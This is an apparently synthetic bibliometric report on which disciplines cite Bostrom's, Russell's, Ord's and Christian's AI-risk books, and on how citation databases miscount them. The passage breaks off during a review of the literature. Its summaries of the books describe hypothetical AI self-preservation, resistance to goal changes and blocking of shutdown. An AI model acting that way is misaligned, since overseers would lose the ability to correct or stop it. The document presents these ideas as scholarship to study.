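# Which academic fields cite the AI risk books of 2014–2020

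## The four books and what a citation can show

Between 2014 and 2020, four books brought the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity to a wide readership. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in 2020. Philosophers, lawyers, policy researchers, social scientists and machine learning researchers have cited them. No published count appears to sort the citations of all four books by discipline. Even a good count would not settle whether differences in citation between fields reflect differences in how far people in each field worked with the books' arguments.

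In this report, *technical AI safety* means research on methods for making AI systems behave as intended, as distinct from philosophical or policy work on AI risk. *AI ethics* means research on the moral and social effects of AI, including fairness, accountability and transparency. A *machine learning venue* is a conference or journal that mainly publishes technical machine learning, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A paper's subject does not determine its venue. For example, a paper on a fairer lending algorithm belongs to AI ethics but may appear at NeurIPS, and a safety researcher may publish in a philosophy journal.

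### The four books

Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*. The press's page for the 2016 paperback presents the book both as original research and as suitable for the general reader. Bostrom recalled in the interview *Letter from Utopia* that he had no real target audience in mind beyond "an earlier version of myself". The book is about a machine that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Scholars cite the book mainly for two theses about such a machine and for the problem that follows from them.

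The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) set it out in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before the book, with the example of a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and uses this definition to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and want to do it. Even if some moral facts move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily install a goal of their choice. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything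 resembling human values.

The companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal reaches into the future can do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to stop people from altering its goals, since a machine that wants paperclips today will end up with fewer of them if it stops wanting them tomorrow. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review in *Futures*, lists cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources as further examples from the book. There are exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

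Together, the two theses imply that a machine could be very capable, pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and have reasons to resist correction. The control problem is how to prevent such a machine from causing harm. Plain instructions are not enough. In an example that Brundage takes from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom considers candidate solutions, such as "oracles" that only answer questions, and finds most of the intuitively appealing ones dangerous. Brundage judges that Bostrom developed none of the better ones far enough for anyone to implement soon, which left the technical work to others.

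Early critics mostly disputed a different claim in the book, that one project might race ahead of all the rest. The economist Robin Hanson objected that innovation is spread across many people and places, so there is no single place to improve intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might stall AI research. Both objections concern how fast and how far a machine could pull ahead, and a reader could accept either and still hold the orthogonality and convergence theses.

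Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Viking published *Human Compatible* in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain. Russell writes for a general audience but also hopes to persuade AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". He challenges what he calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Control engineering (minimise a cost), statistics (minimise a loss) and operations research (maximise a sum of rewards) use the same scheme. But people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and the omissions matter more as the machine gets better at its job.

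Russell's present-day example is the social media algorithm that maximises clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell blames the second method for a good deal of political extremism. *Book Review: Human Compatible*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, disputes this, citing studies that found YouTube's algorithm had no natural tendency to radicalise viewers. This objection weakens the best-known example of the general point about fixed objectives but does not refute the point itself.

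Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence of them. Such a machine would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. In an invented example, a household robot estimates that its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the owner's decision, the owner allows the plan in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore does best to let the owner decide whether to switch it off, though it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain of its objective.

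The result depends on the owner knowing what is good for them and the robot considering the right possibilities from the start. The Slate Star Codex review retells a case from the book in which a person values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence can teach a robot this pattern if it never considered it, but a robot that considers every conceivable pattern never learns anything general. Russell concedes that no working system solves this yet.

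Ord, like Bostrom, is an Oxford philosopher, and he specialises in ethics. Bloomsbury published his book *The Precipice* in March 2020. He cut the jargon to "reach a diverse readership" and moved the technical detail into notes and appendices. The book is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia.

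The most quotable part of *The Precipice* is Ord's comparison of existential risks over the next hundred years. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his estimates as one in ten for AI, about one in thirty for engineered pandemics, about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in six for the total risk. These estimates make AI about a hundred times as great an existential risk as climate change. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord called them best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and said the risk from AI had not clearly risen or fallen. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that hard evidence about unprecedented events is scarce, and that a more sceptical way of estimating could turn one in six into one in a thousand.

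Of the four authors, only Christian does not write as an academic. Publishers Weekly calls him "a writer and lecturer on technology-related issues" in its review of *The Alignment Problem* (Norton, October 2020), while Kirkus Reviews calls him a computer scientist. Christian studied computer science at Brown University, but the book is a work of reporting. He told Polhemus (2020, *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning And Human Values*) that he spent four years researching it and interviewed about a hundred machine learning researchers. Kirkus found the book "technically rich but accessible", so the likely reader is a layperson willing to follow some detail.

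The page for *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) uses the title phrase for situations in which the systems people try to teach do not do what people want or expect. Examples include software that sorts job applications with a gender bias and programs that appear to assess Black and White defendants differently for bail and parole. The book moves from these present-day failures to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, lists topics such as reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide a learner) and curiosity, with their roots in psychology and neuroscience. Christian combines fairness research and safety research to a greater extent than the other three authors do.

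### Differences that could affect who cites them

The four books are by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a science writer, who will reach different readers even when they agree. The Slate Star Codex review treats Russell's book as better proof than Bostrom's that top scientists take AI safety seriously, partly because Russell is "a more domain-relevant expert". If machine learning researchers think so too, they should cite Russell more readily than Bostrom, whatever they think of the arguments. The publisher may also matter, since only *Superintelligence* came from a university press, and a philosopher or lawyer may feel more obliged to answer a book from Oxford University Press than one from a trade publisher. Having a trade publisher is probably less of a disadvantage for Ord, because notes, references and appendices fill nearly half of his 480-page book.

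A stronger effect, I would expect, comes from what else an author could cite instead.

The two theses in *Superintelligence* had already appeared in Bostrom's 2012 paper, which credits two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Russell's proposal draws on papers from his laboratory at Berkeley, and Christian mostly reports other people's published research. A machine learning researcher who wants to build on one of these results has good reason to cite the original paper, so *The Alignment Problem* could be widely read in a laboratory but rarely cited in its papers. Philosophers have less reason to cite the papers instead of the book, because for many of them the book is the fullest statement of the argument.

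A citation may also be weak evidence that someone took up the idea of danger from advanced AI. AI takes up only part of *The Precipice*, which also covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, so an article that cites Ord may have nothing to do with AI. Someone who cites Christian may care only about biased hiring software.

### Four degrees of uptake

Citation counts give every citation equal weight, although authors cite works for different reasons and use them in different ways. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citation, recommends also looking at the citation context, the words around the reference. For the four books, it helps to distinguish four degrees of uptake, each illustrated here with an invented sentence.

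- **Passing citation.** An author names the book, but could delete the reference without changing the argument or method. "Progress in AI has raised hopes and fears, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attests, and we present a faster way to label medical images."
- **Discussion.** An author sets out an argument from the book and defends, amends or rejects it. "Bostrom infers that a capable machine would resist shutdown, but the inference fails for a machine whose goal expires at midnight."
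- **Research problem.** An author turns the argument into something to prove, build or measure. "Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* that uncertainty makes machines deferential; we train agents with varying uncertainty and record how often they block the off switch."
- **Use without naming the book.** An author works with the idea and does not cite the book. "Since almost any objective gives an agent a reason to avoid replacement, we test whether our model tampers with its scheduled shutdown."

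Uptake in this sense does not require agreement. A philosopher who spends twenty pages arguing against the orthogonality thesis has taken it up far more seriously than an engineer who mentions Bostrom in an opening sentence. Not every idea goes through the four degrees in order, either. Russell's laboratory, for example, was working on the control problem before *Human Compatible* appeared.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a hundred philosophy articles and twenty machine learning papers cite *Superintelligence*. Suppose also that seventy of the philosophy articles cite it in passing and thirty discuss it, while five of the machine learning papers cite it in passing and fifteen turn its arguments into research problems. Philosophy leads five to one in citations and still has more articles that discuss the book, but a larger share of the machine learning papers do more than mention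 it (75% against 30%). If another two hundred machine learning papers use the ideas without naming the book, the citation count omits most of the uptake in that field. A gap in citations between two fields is good evidence of a gap in uptake only if authors in both fields cite for similar purposes and are about equally likely to use the book's ideas without citing it, and only after adjusting for how much each field publishes.

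## Citation totals for the four books and how far to trust them

No dated citation total for any of the four books turned up in Google Scholar, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, PhilPapers or Crossref. Undated totals turned up for two of them. AcademicInfluence.com, a website that ranks scholars, lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence* in its profile *Nick Bostrom*, while PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophy, lists 308. Paperguide, a search tool for research papers, also lists 308, but for Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. No comparable figure turned up for *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*.

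| Book | Website | Citations | Page no older than | Problem with the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | AcademicInfluence.com | 611 | 2022 | Lists other people's work as Bostrom's |
| *Superintelligence* | PhilArchive | 308 | 2024 | Dates the book to 2003 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Paperguide | 308 | 2021 | Has a book review in place of the abstract |
| *Human Compatible* | none | no figure | | |
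| *The Precipice* | none | no figure | | |

The years in the table come from the newest works on each page. They suggest that the smaller total for *Superintelligence* is due to narrower coverage, not an earlier count. The totals of 611 and 308 don't show that scholars cite *Superintelligence* twice as often as *The Alignment Problem*, because they come from different websites and Bostrom's book came out six years earlier.

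Comparing two works on the same website is safer. On PhilArchive, *Superintelligence* has 308 citations and *The Superintelligent Will*, the 2012 paper in which Bostrom set out the orthogonality and convergence theses, has 42, a ratio of about seven to one. On AcademicInfluence.com, where the paper has two entries with 140 and 13 citations, the ratio is only four to one. The difference would fit with philosophers preferring the book to the paper more strongly than other scholars do, but the evidence is thin. PhilArchive may also have a second entry for the paper, and the 308 works it lists as citing the book may not all be philosophy, since the archive also has records for articles on smart meters and simulated air combat.

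Citation totals for all of Bostrom's work differ about tenfold between sources. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile built on OpenAlex data, lists 47 papers and about 3,100 citations. The entries on the AcademicInfluence.com list add up to about 8,000, and Bostrom claims more than 31,000 in the *CV* on his website. Definitions explain part of the gap. Rankless counts a citation only if it comes from an indexed paper that has itself been cited, which excludes recent and obscure papers. The CV also dates from 2024 or later and covers books as well as papers.

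The share of Bostrom's citations that go to *Superintelligence* in the AcademicInfluence.com list can be applied to the 31,000 only if it is the same in both places, and databases differ most on books. There is even less data for Ord. Rankless' *Toby Ord* lists 18 papers and 380 citations, but that total is for his papers and can't be used as a total for *The Precipice*.

### Counting the citing fields in OpenAlex

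Anyone who wants a count by discipline would have to make it from a database. Google Scholar is a poor choice because a researcher would have to search it by hand. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) notes that Google Scholar has no public interface through which a program can fetch records. OpenAlex, a free index of hundreds of millions of scholarly works, has one. Its developers claim about twice the coverage of other services and much better coverage of non-English work.

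The count takes four steps.

1. Search for the book by title and author. Open the results, keep every record of the book itself in any edition or language, and note the identifier of each record.
2. Retrieve the works that cite any of those records, using the filter `cites`. Remove duplicates, so that an article that cites two editions counts once.
3. Sort the citing works with the option `group_by=primary_topic.field.id`. OpenAlex gives each work up to three topics and ranks them. The top one is the primary topic, and every topic belongs to a subfield, a field and a domain.
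4. Read a sample of works from each group, correct the mistakes, and publish the date of the search with the result.

The third step groups articles too coarsely for this question. OpenAlex has 26 fields, but none for philosophy or law. Arts and Humanities would include both a philosophy article and one on medieval music, and Social Sciences would include both a law article and a sociological survey. Grouping by `primary_topic.subfield.id` separates these subjects.

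Two OpenAlex defaults can also change the results without warning. OpenAlex's *Work object*, the manual page that defines the fields of a record, explains that searches leave out more than 190 million works unless the user asks for them. Most of these are datasets and records from individual repositories, and their quality is lower. The yearly citation counts in each record go back only ten years, so they no longer include the earliest citations of a book from 2014. Studying its early reception requires grouping the citing works by publication year instead.

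### One book, several records

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent code that publishers register for a journal article, so software can recognise the article however an author abbreviates its title. Trade publishers often do not register DOIs for books. They use ISBNs, each of which identifies a single edition, and OpenAlex users cannot filter works by ISBN. For most of the four books, researchers therefore have to rely on titles, names and years, all of which vary between catalogues.

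PhilArchive dates *Superintelligence* to 2003 instead of 2014 and lists Bostrom as its editor. The Social Science Research Council dates it to 2016, an easier error to understand because Oxford University Press issued the paperback that year under a new ISBN. A Finnish library catalogue recommends citing Ord's book as Bloomsbury, 2021, while the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Book Review: The Precipice* cites it as Hachette, 2020. Both companies published the book.

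An entry for Christian (2021) on BibBase, a website for reference lists, omits the first word of *The Alignment Problem* and gives the title as *ALIGNMENT PROBLEM*. The University of Oxford's psychology department lists the book's publisher as National Geographic Books and its length as zero pages. Russell's *Human Compatible* is subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control* in Britain and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in the United States.

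Any of these variants can create a second record with its own citations. PhilArchive has three entries for Chalmers's essay on the singularity, a forerunner of *Superintelligence*: a journal article with 119 citations, a chapter with 75 and an anthology reprint with 7. Someone who looked only at the first would miss up to 82 of the 201 citations, or about 40 per cent. Adding the three counts could overstate the total, because an article that cites two versions would be counted twice.

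Translations also split a book's citations across separate records. Bostrom's writings exist in more than 30 languages. Computer scientists nearly everywhere publish in English and would tend to cite the English edition. Philosophers and lawyers more often write in their own language and would tend to cite the translation, since their readers will look for it. A count that used only the English record would therefore probably miss more citations from philosophy and law than from computer science. Records split by a wrong page count or publisher should affect all fields about equally.

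### References that end up in the wrong place

A complete set of records does not guarantee an accurate total, because a citation counts only when software matches a bibliography entry to the right record. If the entry has no DOI, the software has to compare titles, names and years.

Citation counts can confuse a book with its reviews. Thorn's review of *Superintelligence* in *Minds and Machines* has a DOI, and its title is Bostrom's name followed by the full title of the book. A careless program that looks for "Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies" could match the review and credit it with a citation of the book. *The Precipice* is at greater risk. Nathan Sears reviewed it in *Governance* in July 2021, and a library catalogue lists the review under the exact title of Ord's book. If an author follows the Finnish library and cites the book as "Ord, 2021", the reference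 matches Sears's review in title and year and differs only in the name. A review in *Bioethics* from November 2022 adds only "by Toby Ord" to the book's title.

Something like this seems to have happened to *The Alignment Problem*. Paperguide's record lists Christian as the author, but the abstract is a complete review by Emily Wenger, then a graduate student in computer science at the University of Chicago. The record also gives the year as 2021, although Norton published the book in October 2020. Most likely, the record began as Wenger's review and software later attached the book's citations to it. If so, most of the 308 citations may well be to the book, but nobody can tell from the total how many are.

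AcademicInfluence.com also credits Bostrom with works he didn't write. It lists *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, which is Brundage's review of Bostrom's book, as well as a paper on the damage that fracture fluid does to permeability, with 44 citations, and one on neural networks for identifying signals. It has separate entries for an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, with six citations, and a "free PDF" of the book, with none. These entries hardly affect the 611, but they show that nobody checked the list by hand.

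PhilArchive shows its citation figure for *Superintelligence* in the reference list of a paper that mostly cites work on AI. The same list includes a 1938 article by A. D. Bales about the logician Alessandro Padoa, published in a French philosophy journal. The intended reference was more likely to Adam Bales, a co-author of a 2024 article on catastrophic risk from AI that is also on the list. The error seems to have come from matching a surname and initials.

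Authors can also choose to cite a related text instead of the book. In 2021 Russell published a short chapter called *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in a Springer volume on digital humanism. Its title is the American subtitle of *Human Compatible*, which makes it easier for software to confuse the two. A researcher who wants a reference for Russell's proposal can cite a few pages that anyone can check instead of a whole book, and reference software will fill in the details from the chapter's DOI. Such a citation is correct and may show as much uptake of Russell's argument as a citation of the book would, but it doesn't appear in the book's total. A careful count would report the chapter's citations on a separate line, and do the same for Bostrom's 2012 paper.

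Some citations never reach a database. American law reviews put their references in footnotes and often have no DOIs, and databases often lack the reference lists of scholarly books, where philosophers and historians publish much of their work. A database that covers only the reference lists of articles will therefore undercount citations from law and the humanities, even if it handles the four books themselves well. The problem is milder in machine learning. Many conference papers have had no DOI, but their citations can often be counted from the preprint, the version posted online before formal publication.

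### Which field a citing work belongs to

The remaining task is to assign each citing work to a discipline, and Rankless shows that such assignments can be misleading. Its profile of Bostrom, a philosopher, lists him as a scholar of astronomy and astrophysics, cognitive neuroscience, and sociology and political science. Rankless puts 22 of his 47 papers under Space Science and Extraterrestrial Life and only four under Philosophy and Theoretical Science.

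There is some logic to this, since Bostrom has written about the cosmological constant, about whether a physics disaster could destroy the Earth, and about "astronomical waste", his term for the cost of delaying the settlement of space. Software that classifies work by its vocabulary could easily mistake this for astronomy. But the same vocabulary is common in the literature on existential risk, which includes the articles most likely to cite *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. If OpenAlex handles those articles as it handled Bostrom, a count by field would overstate how often astronomers cite books on AI risk.

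Rankless lists artificial intelligence first among the fields of Ord, an ethicist, because of four papers on computability and logic that have little to do with machine learning. This kind of error is worse than the one about Bostrom because it is harder to spot. Anyone would question a large number of astronomers in the results, but a few extra computer scientists would go unnoticed.

Neither profile shows which fields cite the two men, although both appear to. According to Rankless, papers on Space Science and Extraterrestrial Life often cite Bostrom, with "22 papers" in brackets, but 22 is the number of Bostrom's own papers on the topic. The figures for the next two topics, 13 and four, are also counts of his own papers, and Ord's profile has the same fault. The text seems to come from a template that uses one set of numbers twice.

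The alternative is to classify a work by its journal. Hajkowicz and colleagues did this for 137 million publications in The Lens, another free database, which assigns the field using the journal's serial number. Leonard Dung's 2023 article on misalignment in present-day language models counts as philosophy by this method because it appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, but software that reads the abstract might well classify it as computer science. The journal is the better guide to who took up the arguments, because it shows which community the author was writing for.

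Journals are less useful for identifying machine learning papers, because the field's main venues are conferences. OpenAlex records whether a work appeared in a journal or at a conference, but its developers say in the manual that the distinction is a hard problem and "one we often get wrong". A researcher who wants to know how many machine learning papers cite *Human Compatible* should therefore list the venues by name and look for papers from each. The researcher must also decide whether to count preprints. OpenAlex tries to keep a preprint and its published version in one record, but many machine learning papers exist only as preprints, and leaving these out would understate the field's interest in the books.

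### Field normalisation

Fields differ enormously in size, so a larger number of citations may only mean that a field publishes more. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing the citations from a field by the field's output. In its simplest form,

rate = (articles in the field that cite the book ÷ all articles in the field) × 10,000.

In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 arts and humanities articles cite *Superintelligence* in one year, as do 500 of 500,000 computer science articles. Computer science has two and a half times as many citing articles but cites the book at half the rate, 10 per 10,000 articles compared with 20 per 10,000 in the arts and humanities.

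One could argue that the denominator should exclude articles that have nothing to do with AI, which are most of those in the humanities. Hajkowicz and colleagues measured the share of AI-related publications by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for 214 phrases connected with AI. They found at least one phrase in 25.7 per cent of computer science publications from 2021, 3.6 per cent of those in the social sciences and 3.2 per cent of those in the arts and humanities. Applying these shares to the invented numbers leaves 128,500 AI-related articles in computer science and 3,200 in the arts and humanities. If all the citing articles are among them, the rate is 39 per 10,000 in computer science and 625 per 10,000 in the arts and humanities, about sixteen times as high.

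A third denominator is the total number of references to books in each field. Philosophers, historians and lawyers often cite books, while machine learning researchers mostly cite conference papers and preprints. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average article in the arts and humanities has 25 references to books and the average computer science article has one. The humanities articles then contain 2.5 million references to books, including 200 to *Superintelligence*, and the computer science articles contain 500,000, including 500 to *Superintelligence*. The book's share of these references is more than twelve times as high in computer science, which puts that field ahead again.

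| Measure (citation numbers invented) | Arts and humanities | Computer science | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing articles | 200 | 500 | Computer science, 2.5 to 1 |
| Per 10,000 articles | 20 | 10 | Humanities, 2 to 1 |
| Per 10,000 AI-related articles | 625 | 39 | Humanities, 16 to 1 |
| Per 10,000 references to books | 0.8 | 10 | Computer science, 12.5 to 1 |

All four rows are correct. The rate per article shows how widely a field cites the book. The rate per reference to a book shows whether the book stands out among all the books the field cites, and it is the fairest to machine learning, where papers rarely cite books. The rate per AI-related article has two weaknesses, although it sounds the most relevant. The 214 phrases also match papers that merely use machine learning as a tool and have no particular reason to discuss the dangers of AI. The rate does not work at all for *The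 Precipice*, since an article on pandemics or supervolcanoes can cite it without containing any of the phrases. Whoever makes the count should publish the raw numbers and each denominator so that readers can choose which rate to use.

Normalisation also matters for trends. According to Hajkowicz and colleagues, the AI-related share of publications rose between 2015 and 2021 from 0.7 to 3.2 per cent in the arts and humanities, and from 17.1 to 25.7 per cent in computer science. If citations of *Superintelligence* rose fourfold in both fields over the same period, they would have grown slightly less than the AI-related share in the arts and humanities but much faster than the share in computer science.

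OpenAlex's normalised score, the field-weighted citation impact, divides the citations a work has received by the number expected for a work of its kind. It therefore adjusts for the field of the *cited* work. A high score for *Superintelligence* would mean that it did well for a book in its own field, whichever fields the citations came from. According to OpenAlex's manual, the score covers only the year of publication and the next three years. That period ended in 2017 for Bostrom's book and in 2023 for the two books of 2020.

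### What AI researchers and social scientists usually cite

A low count for a philosopher's book in AI research would mean little if AI researchers hardly ever cite philosophy. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces references between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards, using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large citation database. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. A short summary, *evolution of AI*, on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website adds that AI research also relies less on psychology and cognitive science than it once did.

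An AI paper that cites Russell follows the usual practice of its field, unlike one that cites Bostrom or Ord. Christian's book is harder to classify because it covers computer science but is written in a journalistic style.

Frank and colleagues also looked at how often other fields cite AI research. AI researchers have published more and more papers, but other fields, including the social sciences, have not increased their citations to match. They connect this with AI's shift from journals to specialised conferences and with industry's growing role in the field. Social scientists are particularly unlikely to cite AI research from conferences or industry.

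That may help a book like Christian's. A sociologist who does not follow conference proceedings can find the same research in plain English in *The Alignment Problem* and cite the book instead. If this happens often, social scientists will cite Christian more than machine learning researchers do, even though both groups use the same findings. This explanation is a guess, since Frank and colleagues did not study citations of popular books, but a study of what social scientists cite *The Alignment Problem* for could test it.

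Frank and colleagues published their study in February 2019, before three of the four books came out. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that more than half of all AI-related publications from 1960 to 2021 appeared in the last five of those years, so much of the literature that could cite the books is too recent for the earlier study to have covered. Hajkowicz and colleagues counted publications that mention AI, not the references in them, so their data can't show which fields cite the books. They also found that by 2021 AI had reached over 98 per cent of the 333 research fields they examined. Philosophers and social scientists now write about AI far more than they did when Bostrom's book appeared, and that alone would raise their citations of all four books.

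## Maps of the research on existential risk and AI ethics

Several groups of researchers have mapped the literature most likely to cite the four books, usually by bibliographic coupling or co-citation. Bibliographic coupling treats two papers as similar when their reference lists overlap, as those of any two articles that cite *Superintelligence* do, and it shows what kinds of papers exist. Co-citation shows which works those papers rely on by linking works that are cited together. For example, an article that cites both *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* creates a link between the two books.

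### Ten clusters of research on catastrophe

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used coupling to map research on existential risk and global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents.

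The program VOSviewer then compared the reference lists, giving a shared reference less weight the more often the whole collection cites it. If 300 of the documents cite *Superintelligence* and only two cite a report on edible leaves, sharing the report counts for 1/2 and sharing *Superintelligence* for 1/300. The report therefore links the two documents that cite it 150 times as strongly. This weighting stops a few famous works from dominating the map, but it also means that the clusters are not groups of people who cite Bostrom or Ord.

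About half of the documents had no connection to the main group, mostly because they shared too few references with it, but sometimes because OpenAlex's reference lists were wrong or missing. Jehn and colleagues also dropped documents that shared only one reference with all the others. The phrase "existential risk" had brought in unrelated papers, such as those on what an illness means for one patient. The nine researchers read titles and abstracts, removed eight irrelevant clusters by majority decision, and later removed three small ones. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The Foundations cluster covers definitions, methods and the ethics of future generations. Five others cover AI, pandemics, climate change, new biotechnologies, and food security after a catastrophe. The remaining four cover transhumanism, governance, risk management, and how people reason about risk.

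The literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and around a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. The AI cluster includes articles that call the danger from AI overstated, as well as work on bias in government software and on whether a machine could be a legal person.

### Where the books appear

Jehn and colleagues ranked works by citations and by OpenAlex's relevance score. The most prominent were Bostrom's 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk", a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice*. They say that *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these, but they give no figures. OpenAlex counts citations from every field, so the book's lead may come mostly from researchers who don't study catastrophes.

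*The Precipice* belongs to the cluster on food security, among papers on supervolcanoes and on making protein from microbes, even though Ord considers AI the greatest existential risk of the coming century. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the book and the cluster share a very interdisciplinary outlook. Ord's long notes on volcanoes, asteroids and nuclear winter may be a simpler explanation, because coupling places a book by the works it cites rather than by who reads it.

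The pairs of clusters that overlap most are Foundations and Climate change, and Foundations and AI. Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap with AI to the early researchers' interest in advanced AI, which led them to cite AI topics in their foundational work. But the Foundations and AI groups publish in different journals. *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. A search of one journal would miss the other group, even though both rely on many of the same works.

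A few people wrote most of the documents in the Foundations cluster, and authorship is even more concentrated in the food security cluster. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger are the two most prolific authors on the whole map. If a group this small habitually cites *The Precipice*, the book can collect many citations without having many readers. According to Jehn and colleagues, researchers elsewhere often discuss existential risk without making it the main focus of their work. Many of their citations of Bostrom and Ord are therefore probably made in passing.

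### Why the search misses readers of Russell and Christian

The search phrases favour Ord's book. Its full title is *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, so a paper that cites it could match the search through its bibliography alone, if OpenAlex has the full text. None of the other three books has either phrase in its title.

Someone who builds on *Human Compatible* has little reason to use those words. A paper on robots that learn what people want by being corrected would discuss preferences, rewards and value alignment (making a machine's goals match human values). A sociologist who cites *The Alignment Problem* in an article on hiring software would write about bias and fairness. Neither paper would be among the 3,437 documents unless its author also mentioned existential risk. This omission fits the aim of Jehn and colleagues, who set out to map work that uses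 the two terms, but it means their map can't be used to compare Russell's or Christian's reception with Ord's.

The search even missed a paper by some of the same researchers on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the paper did not mention either kind of risk by name. The researchers think this is common in specialised research, since a technical paper does not need to restate the concern that motivated it. They also say that much of the more technical research on advanced AI appears on websites such as the Alignment Forum, outside the scholarly indexes.

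### Two reviews of research on dangerous AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in their review *AI going rogue?*, looked only at peer-reviewed work on AI as an existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched two commercial databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for combinations such as "human extinction" with "artificial intelligence", and for "rogue AI". They found 233 records, 159 in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science. They removed 45 duplicates, narrowed the remaining 188 to 110 by reading the abstracts, and excluded another 29 after a full reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 remaining papers.

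The researchers who mapped the 81 papers did not publish a breakdown by discipline or journal. They describe the papers' writers as mostly computer scientists and engineers, and say elsewhere that computer scientists "and some analytical philosophers" dominate the debate. Philosophy seems more prominent than that in the papers they discuss. Three are by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Inquiry*, *Synthese* and *AI & Society*, and others appeared in the philosophy journals *Humana Mente* and *Scientia et Fides*. At least two came from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. These examples are not a random sample, but the full list is public, so anyone could check the claim by looking up the writers' departments.

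In their review, Bareis and colleagues object that many papers compare machines with people, assume that consciousness will emerge from better algorithms, and assign precise-looking probabilities to events whose likelihood nobody can calculate. Their main complaint is that almost none of the papers discuss who owns the computers, where the chips come from, or what technology companies gain from talk of runaway machines. They name a few exceptions, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and declining research productivity make explosive growth in machine intelligence unlikely.

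Some of these gaps may come from how Bareis and colleagues chose the papers. They excluded articles that mention existential risk only briefly, and a political scientist who considers the subject a distraction from corporate power may well give it only one paragraph. They also say that critics seem to publish outside the two databases. The choice of database matters too, since Scopus supplied about two-thirds of the original 233 records. *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026) found that, within AI ethics, Web of Science represents ethics better, while Scopus is stronger on health sciences and current technology.

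The review is also weak evidence about *Superintelligence*. It calls Bostrom a key figure of reference in the 81 papers, but there it cites a 2013 article on preventing existential risk.

An earlier discourse analysis compared the disciplines more directly. It covered academic writing on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent as people. The researcher took texts by "technicians" from Engineering Village, a database for engineering and computer science, and used PhilPapers for texts in philosophy and neighbouring disciplines. This collection also had 81 texts, of which 38 were only in Engineering Village, 39 only in PhilPapers and four in both. The researcher coded each passage on ethics and grouped the codes into debates.

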